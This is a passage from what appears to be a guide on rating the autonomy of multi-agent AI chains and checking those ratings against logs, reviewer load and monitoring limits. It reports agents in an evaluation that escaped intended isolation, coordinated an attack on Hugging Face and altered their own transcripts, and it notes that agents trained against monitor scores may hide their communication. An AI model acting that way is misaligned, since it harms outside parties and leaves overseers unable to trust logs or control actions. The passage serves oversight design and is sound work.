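The best argument for giving a whole chain a single level is that it makes the ratings easier to use. A company that rated six kinds of effect separately in each of 200 chains would have 1,200 levels to assign and keep up to date. A rule such as "a director must approve anything at L4 or above" also needs one level per system. Zheng and colleagues point out that reviewers include lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers, and that people may ignore an overly complex framework or apply it inconsistently. Busy reviewers would probably reduce a profile of several levels to one number anyway, each in their own way.

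Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, argues that one level on a ladder can't describe work by many agents, and separates how far one agent goes alone from how many agents run and who coordinates them. Osmani still offers a single ladder of six levels, on the grounds that coordination only begins near the top. The ladder is easy to remember, but it would rank a group of stock counters working in parallel (level 4) above a single agent that pursued a purchasing goal by itself (level 3).

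To give a single number, the rater also has to consider the system as a whole. Someone filling in a profile row by row might never ask what the agents could achieve together. Asking that changed the rating of the data-repair system at ExxonMobil from C3 to C4. A hurried reader may also be reassured by five rows of a profile and overlook a worrying sixth.

These reasons support having a number, but not calculating it from the agents' levels. The highest level in the profile is just as short, and it always reflects the worst row. The organisation can leave out effects that are both minor and easy to reverse, so that they don't decide the result. Its policy should set the thresholds for both, so that a developer can't adjust them to suit a particular chain.

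The main drawback is that many chains will be L5, because most will have at least one effect that no person approves. Reviewers then can't tell from the level alone which chains to look at first. Adding the effect and its limit helps a good deal. "L5 for payments, no limit" and "L5 for orders, up to €500 in total" are the same level, but a reviewer can see that the first is more urgent. The purchasing chain's entry would be "L5 for payments, no limit", and the obvious first step would be to put a limit on the account that Z pays from.

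## Checking the level against what the chain does

The purchasing chain's profile comes from its design, so each row predicts what will happen when the chain runs. "L4 for orders over €500" predicts that a person will approve every such order before N places it. "L5 for payments" predicts only that nobody has to approve them. A rater can use the logs to test the L4 row and to see how much the agents do under the L5 rows.

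### Five measures from the logs

| Measure | Counting rule | Purchasing run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effects approved on sight | Effects that a person approved after seeing their content ÷ all effects | 0 of 38 orders |
| Links since the last human decision | Handoffs of the task after the last point where a person could refuse | 1 for an order, 2 for a payment, 3 for a freight booking |
| Longest stretch without a human decision | The most effects, and the most time, between one human decision and the next | 38 orders |
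| Share of requests refused | Requests refused ÷ requests answered, with people and machines counted separately | No requests, so no value |
| Agents not on the drawing | Agents in the records that match no point on the drawing | 0 if the records show only P, N and the stock counters; unknown at the supplier and the broker |

The share of orders approved on sight is zero (0 of 38), as expected at L5 for small orders, because the manager approved a plan that listed no items or prices. A rater should calculate the share separately for each row of the profile, and by value as well as by number. Suppose N had also bought a €2,900 centrifuge with the manager's approval. The share for all orders would then be 1 in 39 (3%) by number but €2,900 in €20,000 (15%) by value. An approval counts only if the record shows what was on the manager's screen, so a log entry that just reads "approved" isn't enough.

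The run doesn't test the L4 row, since N placed no order over €500. To test it, the rater can connect N to a dummy ordering system and give it tasks that need large orders. One large order without an approval shows the rating is wrong, but finding none is weaker evidence that the rating is right. If all *n* large orders in a sample had an approval, the true share of large orders without approval could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. That is 10% after 30 orders and 1% after 300, assuming the orders are independent and conditions stay the same.

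The second measure counts the links a task crosses after the last human decision. For the €450 glove order, that decision was the manager's review of P's plan, and the task then crossed one link, from P to N. For a large order the count should be zero, because the manager's approval comes after all the handoffs. The payment for that order still crosses the link from N to Z, where the amount could change. Handoffs vary so much in what they lose that the count is a poor guide to how much of the manager's intention survived. It is more useful as a check on the drawing. If the count for a glove order is two instead of one, N has probably passed the buying to an agent that is missing from the drawing.

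The longest stretch of orders without approval can shorten a lot while the share approved stays low. If N had to stop for the manager's approval at every €2,000 of spending, the manager would approve eight of the 38 orders, or 21%, but N would never place more than four orders in a row without approval, compared with 38 before.

A low share of refusals is hard to interpret. A manager who refuses 1% of requests may have a careful agent, or may be clicking yes without reading. The rater needs other evidence, such as how long the manager spends on each request or whether they notice planted errors.

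Agents can be counted accurately only if the records give each one its own identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances, not just types of agent or models. If N started twelve subagents to compare prices and all of them used N's identifier, the count of agents missing from the drawing would be zero instead of twelve.

### The reviewer's load

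An organisation might respond to a zero in the first row by having a person approve everything. The time this takes is

hours = agents × actions per agent × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

A chain with three levels of subagents and five subagents per agent can reach 155 subagents. If each takes 20 consequential actions, a person receives 3,100 requests to review. At 30 seconds each, these take about 26 hours. If the agents could finish their work in an hour, 26 people would have to review requests at the same time. A fourth level of subagents would raise the review time to 130 hours.

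The same arithmetic can expose approvals that nobody had time to make properly. If the log shows that one person approved all 3,100 requests in an eight-hour day, that person spent an average of at most about nine seconds on each.

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, since a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds. An organisation therefore needs a policy on when an agent should stop and ask, which weighs how disruptive it is to interrupt someone against the risk of letting the agent continue. If the policy sent 5% of the 3,100 requests to a person, reviewing each for two minutes would take just over five hours. Whether this is safer depends on which requests the policy selects.

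### Oversight saturation

The Gradient Institute uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster, and in greater volume, than people can check. Reviewers start to trust the agents' output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills needed to spot a mistake. The log may still show only routine approvals, so saturation can be well advanced before a serious error gets through.

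The Gradient Institute proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. The organisation using the agents tracks how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long they spend on each request, and how often they escalate or overrule one. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. This should work, but it gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

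Sorting requests by risk takes less work. Automated rules handle minor, reversible actions, and people see only those that are novel, uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to have a large impact. But this would not catch 38 small orders that each look minor. It also raises the autonomy level for every effect that no longer goes to a person, so the rater has to change the profile when the organisation starts sorting requests this way.

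Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its tools or undo its work, because someone who can only approve or reject may be unable to act on a problem they notice. The Gradient Institute suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

The best check on saturation is to plant errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewers catch. If the organisation slips 20 bad orders into the manager's queue, some for the wrong laboratory and some for ten times the right quantity, and the manager refuses 12, the detection rate is 60%. The organisation can also have reviewers judge requests from past runs, first with plenty of time and then under a normal load. The difference between the two sets of answers shows what the load makes them miss.

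Planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and reviewers may concentrate harder if they know about the test. The ordering software also has to block the planted orders in case the manager approves them. Still, a detection rate is much better evidence than a count of approvals. Large orders would remain L4 in this example because the levels describe a design. But "L4, reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors" is a less misleading entry than "L4" alone. If the rate is very low, it makes sense to supervise those effects as if they were L5.

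### Oversight illegibility

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may be unable to work out what the agents did. Suppose one laboratory receives the same gloves twice. S2's log shows a sensible count, P's log shows a reasonable summary of three counts, and N's log shows an order that matches P's message. The cause is somewhere in the handoffs between the agents, and no single log is enough to find it. The Gradient Institute calls this problem "oversight illegibility".

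Its remedies mostly make the handoffs easier to follow. Agents can attach a short, fixed-format record to each one, giving the sender, receiver, objective, task and relevant context. Software can map how information moved between the agents, and reviewers can use tools to search, group and summarise the logs.

An organisation can test whether these help by asking a reviewer to explain a finished run. For the purchasing chain, the reviewer might explain why N placed its seventeenth order, what evidence it relied on and where someone could have stopped it. The Gradient Institute suggests measuring how accurate the explanation is, how long it takes, how many handoffs the reviewer misses and how confident the reviewer is. The result is most worrying when the reviewer is confident but wrong.

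The remedies have limits that better tools may not remove:

- A model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it goes on to do, so a clear log can give the wrong explanation.
- If developers train agents against the scores of a monitor, the agents may learn to communicate in ways that the monitor misses. The Gradient Institute recommends keeping those scores out of training.
- Paraphrasing messages between agents removes many hidden signals, but not all of them.
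- A model that summarises the logs may make the same mistakes as the agents it is checking. Foster notes that even leading models can't reliably identify which agent caused a failure, or at which step.

### How people supervise agents in use

Planted errors and reconstruction exercises show what reviewers can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence of people's actual behavior, drawn from Claude Code sessions and from nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers built.

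Users of Claude Code changed how they supervised it as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still supervising Claude, but had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

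That reading is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The reasons for interrupting were also fairly mundane in a sample of interruptions, where 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but nobody knows how many users were watching when they didn't interrupt.

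Watching doesn't count as approval in a rating, so a user who switches from approving each action to watching moves the agent from L4 to L5, even if they supervise it just as carefully. The switch may matter little for code, which people can test and review before release. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way. The switch would matter more for N, which might place and pay for an order before the manager had finished reading about it.

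Customers' agents showed a similar pattern. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement also covers much more than approving an effect after seeing its content, so the share of calls approved that way would be lower still. However, some customers may have people review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

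Anthropic had no reliable way to group customers' separate calls into sessions, so it couldn't follow a customer's task from one agent to the next. A vendor in that position can't count the links in the chain since the last human decision or find the longest stretch without one. The organisation that runs the chain has to record the links and the human decisions itself.

Anthropic could measure how long each turn lasted in Claude Code. The typical turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The longest stretch is the better measure because a rater who recorded only the typical turn would have missed this change.

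These figures come from a period when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on several plans, so fewer people probably approve actions one by one now. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the product, but the 26-hour calculation supports it for large chains. A chain's most important effects may still need approval.

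### Isolated agents that exchanged messages

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. A diagram of the evaluation would have shown each agent as a separate point, with no arrows between them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also delegated work to each other. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that originated with a single coordinating agent.

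The autonomy level might not have changed, because agents in an automated evaluation presumably have nobody to consult and so would have been L5 from the start. The limit recorded beside the level turned out to be wrong. A profile of "L5, effects inside the test environment only" would have had to become "L5, effects on other companies' systems, no known limit". An organisation that had recorded only the level would have seen no reason to change it. The count of agents missing from the drawing would also have stayed at zero, since each agent had its own point and only the arrows between them were missing. To catch a case like this, a rater also has to check the records for messages and handoffs that match no arrow.

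The case also shows that logs can be unreliable, because the agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. A rater should therefore compare an agent's own log with records that the agent can't change. For the purchasing chain, N's log should show 38 orders, the bank statement should show 38 payments, and the suppliers' invoices should total €17,100. If the bank statement shows 41 payments, the rater should rely on it rather than on N's log.

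The investigators spent six days working at OpenAI. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, so the totals are approximate. These limitations don't cast doubt on the main finding that agents meant to work alone had worked together on a large scale.

### Subagents in a different permission mode

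The second case is a much smaller discrepancy, between a product and its documentation. In Claude Code, a dynamic workflow is a script that can start hundreds of subagents. Anthropic's documentation used to state that these subagents ran in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, whatever mode the user's session was in. In June 2026 the security firm PromptArmor tested version 2.1.168 and found that the subagents ran in the session's mode instead. It published this finding in *Claude Dynamic Workflows use Incorrect Permissions*.

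The effect on a rating depends on which mode the user had chosen.

| Session's mode | File edits in the project | Most other commands |
|---|---|---|
| As documented, for any session | L5 | L4 |
| In practice, manual approval | L4 | L4 |
| In practice, auto mode | L5 | L5, with a machine reviewer |
| In practice, prompts switched off | L5 | L5 |

A rater who relied on the documentation would have overstated human control in the last two rows, the ones PromptArmor warned about. In a session with manual approval, the same rater would have judged the subagents slightly more autonomous than they were.

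Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the report publicly, but it changed the documentation. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* stated that these subagents follow the same rules as any others, and by default a subagent takes the mode of the main conversation. This matches what PromptArmor had observed. PromptArmor also described the problem as inaccurate documentation, which could lead organisations to approve workflows in the belief that the subagents have limited access.

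A short test would have caught this. The rater starts a workflow in the mode people actually use, has a subagent attempt a harmless command that should need permission, and checks whether a permission request appears.

The launch of a workflow deserves the same attention. Anthropic explains that in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before the first workflow and treats a yes as consent to later ones. With the ultracode setting on, it doesn't ask at all. The last human decision about a run with hundreds of agents may therefore be an approval the user gave for a different task months earlier.

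### When to rate the chain again

A rating describes the chain as it was when someone checked it. Some changes to the chain call for a new rating even if nothing has gone wrong.

| Event | What may have changed | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The effects within reach | The link table, and a row in the profile for each new effect |
| A new supplier | Who acts beyond the organisation's boundary, and under which contract | The outside party's entry and the cap on what it can cost |
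| A new model | How often the agent asks, and what it passes on | The tests with large orders, and a comparison of the handoffs with the plan |
| A new depth limit | The largest possible number of agents | The drawing and the reviewer's load |
| A new standing rule | Which actions no longer wait for a person | The trace for every effect that the rule covers |
| A measure outside its range | Possibly any of the above | A search for the cause, then whatever it affects |

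An update to the surrounding software is another of these events, because it can change a level even when no setting changes. Before version 2.1.267 of Claude Code, a subagent's own file could turn off its permission prompts even if the main conversation used manual approval. According to Anthropic, a subagent now runs without prompts only if the main conversation does. That update alone could have moved a subagent with such a file from L5 to L4.

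Replacing an agent's model matters most where the agent decides when to ask. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. With another model, N might consult P less often about brands and quantities, but the €500 check in the ordering software would work as before.

The organisation should set the range for each measure before it looks at the results. For the purchasing chain, there should be no order over €500 without the manager's approval and no agent inside the organisation that is missing from the drawing. At €450 an order, the €20,000 budget covers 44 orders, so a longest stretch of more than 44 means something has changed. N may be placing smaller orders, or the budget may no longer hold. Setting other ranges takes several runs because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, as *Risks and Controls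 for Multi-Agent Systems* points out.

Some events require repeating only some of the checks. A new glove supplier affects the rows for shipments and freight, and perhaps the one for messages. A new model for P affects everything below it, because P writes the instructions that the other agents follow. The manager's organisation won't hear about some changes, such as the supplier replacing X, so a rating should carry an expiry date, after which someone repeats the checks even if no one has reported a change.
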